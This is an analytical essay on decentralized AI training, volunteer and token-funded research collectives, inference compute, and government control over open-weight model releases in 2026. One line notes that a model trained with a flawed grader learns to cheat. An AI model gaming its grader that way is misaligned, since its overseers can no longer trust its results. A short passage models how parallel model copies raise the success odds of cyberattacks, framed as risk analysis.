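The 1,000 is probably a round number. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model and the largest run known at the time, so Grok 4 must have taken about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Consilience 40B used $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 1,700 times less, and closing that gap would take 5.4 years.

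These are all 2025 models. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, which was eight months old by then. If frontier compute kept growing at 5 times a year, the gap between Covenant-72B and the frontier was closer to 3,000 times. Nobody outside the companies can be sure, because Epoch AI has little data on the size of closed models since early 2025. For decentralized training to stay on the trend from Consilience, it would need a run of about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the end of 2026, twelve times the size of Covenant-72B's.

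The result depends heavily on the growth rates. For a gap of 2,000:

| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5 times | 5.5 |
| 20 times | 3 times | 4.0 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 11.0 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 6.3 |
| 5 times | 5 times | never |

There is a decent case that frontier compute growth will slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting more compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow their own a third faster than the total. Within five years they use about 80 percent. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production, which is currently roughly tripling each year. For their compute to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending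 every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. But this slowdown might not arrive until around 2030, too late to make much difference to a network trying to catch up by then.

Continued growth of 20 times a year is harder to believe in, because a project with a few dozen chips can grow that much by adding a few hundred more, whereas one with 100,000 chips would need another 1.9 million.

On current trends, the largest frontier run in late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. About 60 volunteers were training Pluralis-8B at any one time, and together they supplied at most 28 H100-equivalents, or about half of one each. At that rate, matching the 2027 run would take more than five million volunteers, and their machines would still be less efficient than a data center.

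### How large could a network get?

To find a realistic upper limit, Epoch AI looked at what other networks have achieved. Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. People let it use their computers to simulate how proteins move, which helps with the search for new drugs. At its peak, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it performed $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days that would come to

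$$2.43 \times 10^{18} \times 100 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is about as much as GPT-4 needed and a twenty-fifth of what Grok 4 needed. The estimate is generous because the volunteers' computers could work on separate simulations without waiting for one another, and because the pandemic kept volunteers enthusiastic in a way few networks can count on.

Bitcoin is a better guide to what people will contribute when they are paid. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion. Mining chips can't train AI models, but the same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, large enough for a training run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's. That would have been a frontier run in 2025, but Colossus 2 already draws more than a gigawatt, and OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in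 2026.

Bitcoin is also a limited model for escaping government control. Epoch AI based its estimate on the costs of IREN, a mining company that reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When a network pays well, companies build industrial sites for it, and a government can find those about as easily as it finds data centers. Contributors to Covenant-72B were each expected to provide at least eight data-center chips, so the project was already closer to industrial mining than to Folding@home.

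The third possibility is to use AI chips that would otherwise be idle. One percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would be 160,000. If they ran for 100 days at 30 percent of their peak speed, a common assumption for data centers, they could do about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, nearly enough to train Grok 4. So a network could train a model of nearly that scale with a small share of the world's chips, but the owners would have to lend their chips for months at a time when they could rent them out at rising prices. Nobody knows how many chips are idle for that long.

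Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were in 2025. It says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. That looks too optimistic, because runs that grow 20 times larger each year would be 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. Decentralized training would then reach even the higher limit, the one based on Bitcoin, about halfway through the five and a half years it needs to catch up. Better chips would raise the limit, but frontier developers would have them too.

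Epoch AI therefore does not expect decentralized runs to catch up this decade. Even if both trends held, they would not catch up until mid-2031, and the efficiency losses from merging many copies would delay them further. The richest companies are unlikely to help, because they can afford data centers that do the job better.

### What the enthusiasts can say

Brukhman answers that a network can pay its contributors and becomes more powerful as more people join. That is a fair objection to the comparison with Folding@home, which paid nobody. But Bitcoin did pay its contributors, and its $30 billion is roughly what the AI industry spends in eleven days. A decentralized AI network would have to attract far more money than the most successful cryptocurrency has, while competing for chips with the richest companies in the world.

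A decentralized network could matter without matching the frontier's compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, four points below GPT-5, after a training run of less than $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A network of Folding@home's size could do more than four times that in 100 days. Even if it needed 2.4 times as much hardware as a data center for the same work, it would have more than enough computing power to train a model like V3.2.

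A decentralized project would also need DeepSeek's data and skill, and possibly a closed model's answers to train on. Compute alone did not make V3.2 good, as Consilience's poor results show. Still, the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, and Epoch AI does not expect decentralized runs to fall very far behind the frontier. It also points out that such runs would make regulation less effective if the rules depend on training taking place in large data centers.

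For now, hardly anyone would choose a volunteer-built equivalent of V3.2 when Moonshot and Z.ai give away better models. The case for building one would be much stronger if those companies stopped releasing theirs.

### Running a model takes chips too

The concentration of computing power does nothing to prevent the easiest route to frontier AI outside any state's control, in which a company that already has chips trains a model and publishes it. But that concentration does limit what people can do with the model afterwards.

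At four bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 chips just to hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and needs more for long tasks or many users. As H100s usually come in servers of eight, most people would use three servers, or 24 chips in total. The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory, because each token may need different weights, so all of them have to stay in memory.

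A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford chips like these, but almost nobody would buy them for personal use. Epoch AI prices a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips at about $3 million, so 18 would cost around $750,000. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed.

Two users of the same free model can differ greatly in how many copies they can run. Someone with 18 chips can run one copy of K3, while OpenAI, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, could in principle run nearly 100,000. This comparison is rough because H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory, and OpenAI uses about half of its compute for research and training.

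The number of copies matters because a model does not always succeed at the first attempt. In the British and American tests, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

If each attempt at an attack independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 44. An attacker with many chips can make all 44 attempts at once, or try thousands of networks, while one running a single copy of the model has to choose a target and wait. Defenders benefit too, since a company or government with thousands of copies can search its own software for weaknesses much faster than a small group of attackers can.

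Recent models also do better when they can reason for longer, and a copy that works on a research problem for a month can try more ideas than one that works on it for an hour. If AI systems begin to do most AI research themselves, a laboratory running 100,000 copies would have a large advantage over one running ten, even if both used the same weights. Whoever has the chips might then build the next frontier model and decide not to publish it.

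How much this protects governments depends on the danger. For some kinds of harm, such as instructions for making a weapon, a single copy may be enough, and a rival's 99,999 extra copies do not cancel it out. In contests such as cyber defense, scientific research or business, the outcome depends on how much each side can run compared with the other. Free weights spread the power to cause the first kind of harm much more evenly than the power to win these contests.

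Running a given model also gets cheaper every year. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so the same money buys twice as much computing power after a little more than two and a half years. Models also become smaller for a given level of ability. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size. If someone fit K3's abilities into a quarter as many weights, the weights would take up 350 gigabytes and fit on five H100s instead of 18.

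Models that run on an ordinary home computer are still much weaker. Qwen 3.8-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which fits on a good gaming card, but it scores less than half as much as K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. People could instead split a large model between their machines, as Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project did to generate training data on scattered computers. Every token would then have to travel from machine to machine, so answers would probably be slow.

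Cheaper chips and smaller models will put today's frontier abilities within reach of far more people in a few years. But hyperscalers benefit from them too, so these advances won't increase a small group's computing power relative to Google's.

### Companies and states can spread out their training too

Large companies have their own reason to train one model at several sites. A data center of the size they want can use more electricity than one place can supply. American grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more, and power companies worry about building expensive lines for a customer that might go bankrupt.

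Epoch AI worked out how a company could get around this with 23 data centers in the eastern half of the United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together they would have 10 gigawatts of power and could perform the run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in about 100 days. The company would use standard data parallelism, the method that would take thousands of years over home internet connections.

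The imagined model has 72 trillion weights and learns from 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the sites would have to make

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 10^{12}}{1.1 \times 10^9} \approx 1.8 \text{ million}$$

updates, one every 4.8 seconds. To lose no more than 5 percent of the time, they would have to exchange their gradients in under a quarter of a second. The signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber, which leaves enough time to send the data if each link carries 6 petabits per second. That is 100 million times the upload speed of a typical home connection.

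Such a network would cost about $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion the company would pay to build the data centers, excluding chips. A rich company can buy faster cables instead of finding ways to communicate less, as volunteers must. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

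Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get one, because long links can break, permits for cables across several states are complicated, and some future training method might need more communication than the cables allow. Epoch expects single sites for projects of up to about a gigawatt, and several linked sites for projects above 10 gigawatts.

Spreading out the training would not put such a company beyond its government's reach. The company would still own every site, and even the smallest in Epoch AI's example uses 300 megawatts, enough to show up in permits and satellite images. The main risk is that regulators write a rule based on the size of each individual data center and so miss that 23 of them are training one model.

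States could use the same technique. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, recommend that European governments prepare for it. They count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026 and 1.4 million in the United States. Both counts are much lower than Epoch AI's, so only the ratio is useful for comparison. Europe's chips are also spread across clusters that are each too small for frontier training.

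If all 123,000 chips trained one model for 100 days at 30 percent of their peak speed, they could do about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the compute used to train Grok 4. This is an upper limit, because Europe would have to stop using the chips for anything else. But it shows why pooling is attractive to a region with a fair number of chips and no giant data center.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think pooling would help most with electricity and politics. Several countries could process applications for smaller sites at the same time, and each would get some of the jobs and investment. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European countries already share supercomputers, could be a starting point. But pooling wouldn't create new chips. Counting everything now planned or likely, Europe would have 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, compared with at least 19.4 million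 in the United States.

A pool like this would give European governments more say over frontier AI, since they would help pay for it and approve its sites. It would also make a halt harder to negotiate, because the United States and China would need Europe's agreement as well as each other's.

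## Can a loose research collective do the work of a laboratory?

A group that gathered enough chips would still have to do the rest of a laboratory's work. A frontier laboratory employs researchers, collects data, and builds training environments, which are practice tasks paired with software that grades a model's attempts. It tests ideas in long experiments before each big training run and learns from how customers use its products, and someone there decides what to train next. People with no common employer have been trying to do this work together since 2020, with mixed results.

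### EleutherAI and BigScience

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat group of volunteers who wanted an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They had no office or salaries. They assembled the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, and in 2021 released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that did about as well as the similarly sized version of GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in 2022, but the largest GPT-3 was almost nine times bigger.

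The volunteers had the skills but needed chips, which Google provided for GPT-J through a free research program and the cloud company CoreWeave provided for GPT-NeoX-20B. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, left to start a company. In 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit with paid staff and corporate donors, and it now works mostly on datasets, evaluation and how models work internally. Its testing software is still widely used, and Lidin and colleagues used it for their comparison of Covenant-72B.

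BigScience was a one-year research workshop that started in 2021. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, organized it, and more than 1,000 researchers signed up. The French government gave them time on a public supercomputer near Paris, worth about €3 million. In 2022 they used 384 of its chips for three and a half months to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that handles 46 human languages. By the usual rule of thumb this took

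$$6 \times 176 \times 10^9 \times 366 \times 10^9 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

BLOOM used slightly more compute than GPT-3 had two years earlier, but it did worse on many English tests, probably in part because less than a third of its training text was in English. The workshop that trained BLOOM then ended as planned, and most participants went back to their own work. Four years later, Covenant-72B used only about a quarter more compute than BLOOM.

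### What people can contribute besides chips

Data is the easiest thing for a collective to get, because so much of it is public. Pluralis-8B was trained on FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face had filtered from a nonprofit's archive of the web. Covenant-72B was trained mainly on another public dataset, DCLM. It also used Google's method of splitting text into tokens and the general design of Meta's Llama 3. Collectives have much less access to private data, such as problems that laboratories pay experts to write. They also face the same copyright disputes as companies. In 2023 the Pile's host took down its collection of pirated books after a complaint.

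Training environments suit a collective even better. An accountant could write a bookkeeping task and its grader in a few days without coordinating with anyone. Prime Intellect opened a public library for such environments in 2025. But a model trained with a bad grader learns to cheat, and finding bad graders takes test runs and skilled reviewers.

Feedback from users is harder to get, because people who download a model do not usually report how they use it. In 2023 the German nonprofit LAION asked volunteers to write and rate conversations for a chatbot called Open Assistant. About 13,500 people produced some 160,000 messages before the project closed later that year. By mid-2025 ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or roughly 160,000 every six seconds.

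Long experiments are a bigger weakness. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of its models. A collective can test ideas on small models, as Pluralis did with one of 1 billion weights, but it usually gets one attempt at full size. Covenant-72B's improvement slowed late in training. The organizers made each merged update move the weights less, lowering the setting from 1 to 0.65, and that helped. They did not have the resources to repeat the training and test whether another setting would have been better.

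That decision also needed someone who understood the problem and had the authority to act. The Covenant-72B paper has nine authors, and the Pluralis-8B paper has twelve, all from Pluralis. The other participants mostly contributed machines, while a small team in each project did the research, much as in an ordinary start-up.

### The collectives of 2026 are mostly companies

| Group | Decentralized model | Who could contribute | Money behind it |
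|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Research | Consilience 40B | Approved participants | $50 million round in 2025, led by the crypto investor Paradigm |
| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | More than $20 million by early 2025, with Founders Fund as lead investor |
| Covenant AI | Covenant-72B | Anyone, but with at least eight B200 chips expected | Tokens from the Bittensor network |
| Pluralis Research | Pluralis-8B | Anyone whose machine passed the checks, about 60 at a time | $7.6 million from investors including CoinFund and Union Square Ventures |

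Nous Research's origins are the closest to EleutherAI's, since it grew out of an online group that refined other people's open models. It is now an American company, and Prime Intellect has its headquarters in San Francisco. All four groups have founders or executives whom a court could summon. Investors can also pressure them, for instance by refusing more money if a project brings legal trouble.

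Pluralis says models should be "owned by the collective", but people must apply to the company to help plan its future training runs. One of Brukhman's two main examples of decentralized training also came from a company in which his own firm, CoinFund, had invested (Fortune, 2025).

Pluralis also supplied 44 of the roughly 100 machines in the Pluralis-8B run at any one time, according to Avraham and colleagues. Its progress since then has been uneven. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-weight model from September 2026, but it was a test of new software and used about a sixth of Pluralis-8B's compute.

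### Volunteering

Volunteers have given science a lot of computing power. SETI@home attracted over 5 million participants, who let their computers search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, according to *GPT@home* by Gensyn, another company that builds decentralized training networks. Folding@home's volunteers contributed to more than 200 scientific papers. The economic argument is that many people own a computer that is idle for much of the day, and some will lend it to a cause they like.

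Volunteers also pay for the electricity, which limits how much they will give. Free riding is not a serious problem while each person's cost is small, but it becomes one when a volunteer has to run an expensive graphics card at full power for weeks to make something that everybody else gets for free. Some SETI@home participants cheated even though they had nothing to gain financially.

Pluralis-8B had more applicants than places. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 applicants by internet address, of whom 404 never got in. Those admitted typically waited almost six hours. Even if all 612 had joined at once with machines like those of the admitted volunteers, their combined hardware would have equalled only about 300 H100s.

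### Tokens

Covenant AI paid its contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues its own currency, TAO. The network divides new tokens among projects called subnets, and each subnet rewards people for useful work. Contributors therefore get paid before anyone has sold access to a model. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) supports paying contributors by citing Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what 350,000 H100s would draw. Electricity use overstates Bitcoin's scale, though, because its whole network is worth only about as much as one large AI data center.

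The money for tokens comes largely from people who hope the price will rise, and it can disappear quickly. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reports that TAO fell from about $338 to $253 overnight in April 2026. A contributor whose costs had been 80 percent of the reward would have gone from profit to loss.

It is also unclear how a good model makes the token more valuable. Covenant AI published its model under a license that lets anyone use it, and they don't need TAO to do so. If speculators lose interest, the network has no income from the model to replace their money.

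Paying for work gives people a reason to fake it. Covenant-72B's validator tested whether submitted updates improved the model, but Long also discusses a financial deterrent. Each contributor puts down a deposit, the network redoes a random sample of the work, and anyone it catches cheating loses the deposit. Suppose the network pays $r$ for a piece of work that costs $c$ to do, and checks a share $p$ of all submissions. If cheating costs nothing, honest work pays better when the deposit $S$ satisfies

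$$r - c > (1-p)r - pS, \qquad \text{or} \qquad S > \frac{c}{p} - r$$

If work costs $9 to do and pays $10, and 5 percent of submissions are checked, the deposit must exceed $170. Long acknowledges that locking up money is a disadvantage. It would be hardest on the small contributors whom decentralization is supposed to include. The checks also have to tolerate small differences, because two machines correctly running the same calculation may round numbers differently.

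### Shares in a model nobody can copy

Like Brukhman, Long doubts that companies will keep giving expensive models away. Pluralis would instead give contributors shares in proportion to the computing they provide. The network would spread the finished model over many machines, and users would need credentials from the shareholders to run it. Extracting the full weights would have to cost more than training the model from scratch. Otherwise somebody could copy the model to a data center, where Long expects it would run more cheaply, and undercut the network.

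This deals with free riding better than the other schemes, because people who neither contribute nor pay get no access. But it also depends on an unusual number of conditions. Pluralis-8B showed that volunteers can train a model in pieces, but not that the pieces are impossible to steal. Customers would also pay for a slower service while companies such as DeepSeek give their models away. Long cites an earlier volunteer network, Petals, that ran a 70-billion-weight model at up to 6 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes nearly two minutes.

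Sacra's *Tokenized Ownership of Trained Models* describes a similar plan at Prime Intellect, which would give shares to people who contribute data or code as well as chips. The company would earn fees for coordinating the contributors.

Long expects the prospect of profit to steer contributors toward useful models, and suggests starting with small, specialized ones while the network grows. But profit would steer them toward what customers will pay for, which may not be what most participants want. If votes came with shares, the owners of the most chips would have the most votes. A large cloud company could contribute one of its clusters and outvote thousands of people with gaming computers. Long concedes that bigger contributors would have more influence, though he expects power to be less concentrated than it is now.

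### A fight over who was in charge

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing Covenant-72B. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) explains that three people jointly approve Bittensor's upgrades. Dare said that one of them, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled the other two and had cut off Covenant's token rewards. Dare and Steeves had worked closely together and were among the coauthors of a 2025 paper on the system that scores contributors' work.

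Steeves denied it. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he could not suspend rewards but had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets, which affected their rewards as any sale would. He called the sales small and said the subnets were not running. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrades. Even if his account is accurate, a large token holder can reduce a research project's income by selling.

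Others blamed Dare. In *The Bittensor Schism*, TAO Daily asks whether his exit was a "rug pull", crypto slang for founders cashing out and abandoning their investors. Neither side's accusations have been proved. Covenant-72B's weights were already public, so nobody lost access to the model. Under Pluralis's scheme, by contrast, members who left after a dispute with the majority could not take a copy.

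### How far the comparison with Linux and Wikipedia goes

Brukhman says that decentralized training follows the same principle as Wikipedia and open-source software. The comparison works for much of what surrounds a model. Thousands of people can write training environments, clean data or fix code separately, and copying the results costs almost nothing. It works less well for training the model itself:

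| | Linux and Wikipedia | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | Somebody's time and an ordinary computer | About $1 million for Covenant-72B, hundreds of millions at the frontier |
| Finding out whether it worked | Often minutes or days | Weeks or months |
| Undoing a mistake | Restore the previous version | Return to an earlier checkpoint and pay for the computing again |
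| Combining many people's work | Each change affects a small part | Each update can affect the whole model |
| Leaving after a disagreement | Copy everything and carry on | Copy the weights, if they are public, then find more chips |

The $1 million estimate assumes H100s that run at 30 percent of peak speed and rent for $2.50 an hour. It excludes staff and failed experiments.

Whether a loose collective can do a laboratory's work depends mostly on how much each attempt costs. Wikipedia can let strangers edit its articles because a bad edit is easy to fix. A $100 million training run is too expensive for strangers to try out their ideas on, so a few people have to choose among the ideas beforehand. They need either the money to pay for the run or the trust of whoever is paying.

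A project can have strong leadership and still follow the Linux model. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, still has the final say over its core, and companies such as Intel and Google pay many of the people who write it, because they all use Linux and none of them needs to own it. Companies might fund an open model for the same reason, but the model would then depend on them, much as open-weight models depend on companies now.

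The chess program Stockfish, which volunteers have supported with computing power since 2013, may be a better example for AI collectives. When a developer suggests a change, the volunteers' machines play thousands of games between the old and new versions, and the change stays if the new version does better. Each test is small and has a clear result, so good ideas can come from anyone. A collective could use the same approach for training environments or small, specialized models.

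### Would AI researchers help?

AI systems that do research could give small groups the staff they lack. Both leading American laboratories say such work is becoming common, though the figures are their own. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

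A collective could use such a system to write software, watch a training run overnight or check environments that strangers submit, but the collective would still need people with good judgment. OpenAI says that humans set its research priorities, and an outside test suggests why. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

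If the systems improve enough to replace the researchers as well, small groups could fall further behind. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 researchers and a million chips, while a collective has 20 researchers and 1,000 chips. If AI systems take over the research and each needs the same number of chips, both groups get more done, but the laboratory goes from having 100 times as many researchers as the collective to having 1,000 times as many. The AI researchers' experiments also need chips, and the laboratory can keep its best systems private while the collective has to use open-weight ones.

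The collective would gain most in areas where experiments need little compute, such as finding better ways to train over slow connections. It would gain much less from having many good ideas that each need a full-size training run to test.

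## Can governments stop open releases?

Nearly everyone who trains a large model, including most of the collectives, works for a company that some government can give orders to. A government therefore has its best chance to stop an open release while the developer still holds the only copy of the weights. On release day it has perhaps a few hours to act, and hosting sites matter most then. After that it can make the model harder to use, but it can't get the weights back.

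### Before, during and after a release

| | Before release | On release day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Restrain American developers, who can go to court | Order American hosting sites to remove the files | Ban the model from government use and put pressure on companies that host it |
| China | Refuse Chinese developers a license, or just tell them to wait | Order Chinese hosting sites to remove the files | Punish misuse at home, with little influence abroad |
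| European Union | Require tests and documents from anyone who offers a large model in Europe | Restrict the model's availability in Europe | Fine the developer |
| Other countries | Very little, unless the developer is local | Block websites at home | Control use by their own companies and agencies |

China hardly needs a new law to stop a release. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have most of their staff there, so a phone call from the right official would probably be enough. Moving abroad may not protect a developer. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. A Chinese security review then led to the deal's reversal, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

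American developers can challenge the government in court. In February 2026, a presidential directive told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A judge blocked parts of the government's action within a month, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

On release day, everything happens quickly. Kimi K3 fills 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight, so someone with a one-gigabit connection needs

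$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^9 \text{ bits per second}} \approx 11{,}200 \text{ seconds} \approx 3 \text{ hours}$$

to download it, and can store it on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. A government that hears about a release the next morning is already too late. Meta learned this with the first Llama in 2023, which it gave only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody shared the weights over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept spreading.

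Most people, though, look for models on Hugging Face rather than BitTorrent. More than 18 million users had shared at least 3 million models there by September 2026, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. That month Nvidia confirmed it would buy the company, and the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Two people quoted in NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* said the Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia take control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies.

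Hugging Face is already an American company, so Nvidia's purchase does not give Washington any new legal power over it. The purchase could still make government pressure more effective, because Nvidia needs export licenses and has much more to lose from a quarrel with the government. But Nvidia also sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has a good reason to keep the site open.

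If Hugging Face dropped Chinese models, people could get them from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. They could check a copy for tampering by comparing its hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the one the developer had published, as DoorDash already does with its model files. Removing a model from Hugging Face would barely inconvenience a determined user. It would matter more to cautious companies, whose lawyers would notice that the main American site no longer carried the model.

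After release, a government can still pressure the hosting companies that most people need to run a model as large as K3. It has no comparable way to stop people from running a smaller model that fits on a gaming computer.

### What happened in 2026

In an unpublished letter of June 12, the US Commerce Department required export licenses for foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which made Anthropic take both models offline. At a G7 summit lunch that month, President Macron of France warned that the United States would also damage its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" overnight. A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 with additional safeguards. In late July, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review.

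Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites a congressional report on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 percent of the tokens that Americans requested through the service.

It is hard to tell how much the June order had to do with this. According to the report, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, say they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, which would be reason enough to switch even without fear of an American ban.

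The day after Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, Xi Jinping called on countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness". Many observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi then turned to risk awareness, security and "controllability". Chinese officials have paired development with security since at least 2014, so the speech is weak evidence that the releases will continue. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* was already discussing reports that Beijing might restrict exports of its most advanced models.

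US officials were considering how to keep Chinese models out. The White House preferred banning particular models to imposing a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes milder options, such as procurement restrictions and security warnings.

Technology companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that open models create competition and let customers keep control of their data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. Many signatories had a financial interest in open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had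 signed the letter.

On August 4 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, says the framework applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, which developers would submit voluntarily. American open-weight models were exempt, though the government might review them later if they made a big advance. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders have to rely on unnamed sources for its contents.

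If the purpose is to catch dangerous models, it makes little sense to exempt open models and not closed ones. A company that finds a problem in a closed model after release can fix it for every user at once, while the maker of an open model can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. The exemption does little harm for now, because the best American open models are weaker than the Chinese ones.

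### China's switch

On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the details. A developer would need a license to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- It took at least $10^{26}$ FLOP to train.
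- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

The three conditions would differ greatly in their effects. On the first, ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached $10^{26}$ FLOP by October 20, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Only four Chinese models, including K3, had the 2 trillion weights in the second condition, and developers could avoid it by building slightly smaller models. The third could cover almost any good model, because the draft does not name a ranking and there are many to choose from. Developers could hardly avoid it without making their models worse.

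China's AI export order would require a license to install a model on machines abroad, but not to sell access to it over the internet. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* describes this as a way to keep foreigners dependent on Chinese providers. A foreign company can lose access overnight to a model hosted in China, but not to one whose weights it has.

The draft is also lenient toward open releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and developers who want to publish new weights could get "automatic authorization". *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the state-run Global Times, describes this as immediate approval upon filing. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said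 it was unclear what that would mean in practice. Officials could later start refusing approval without a new law.

The automatic route would cover only technologies that need a license. The draft would ban other exports, including AI tools that write malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft may already be changing what Chinese companies release, though they could also have acted out of ordinary caution.

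One part took effect immediately, and since October 16 companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights to foreign users as an example and warns companies not to treat the draft's exemptions as already law. A few weeks after the registration requirement began, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is well above the proposed size threshold. Either the government knew about the release and allowed it, or the requirement does not yet cover open releases.

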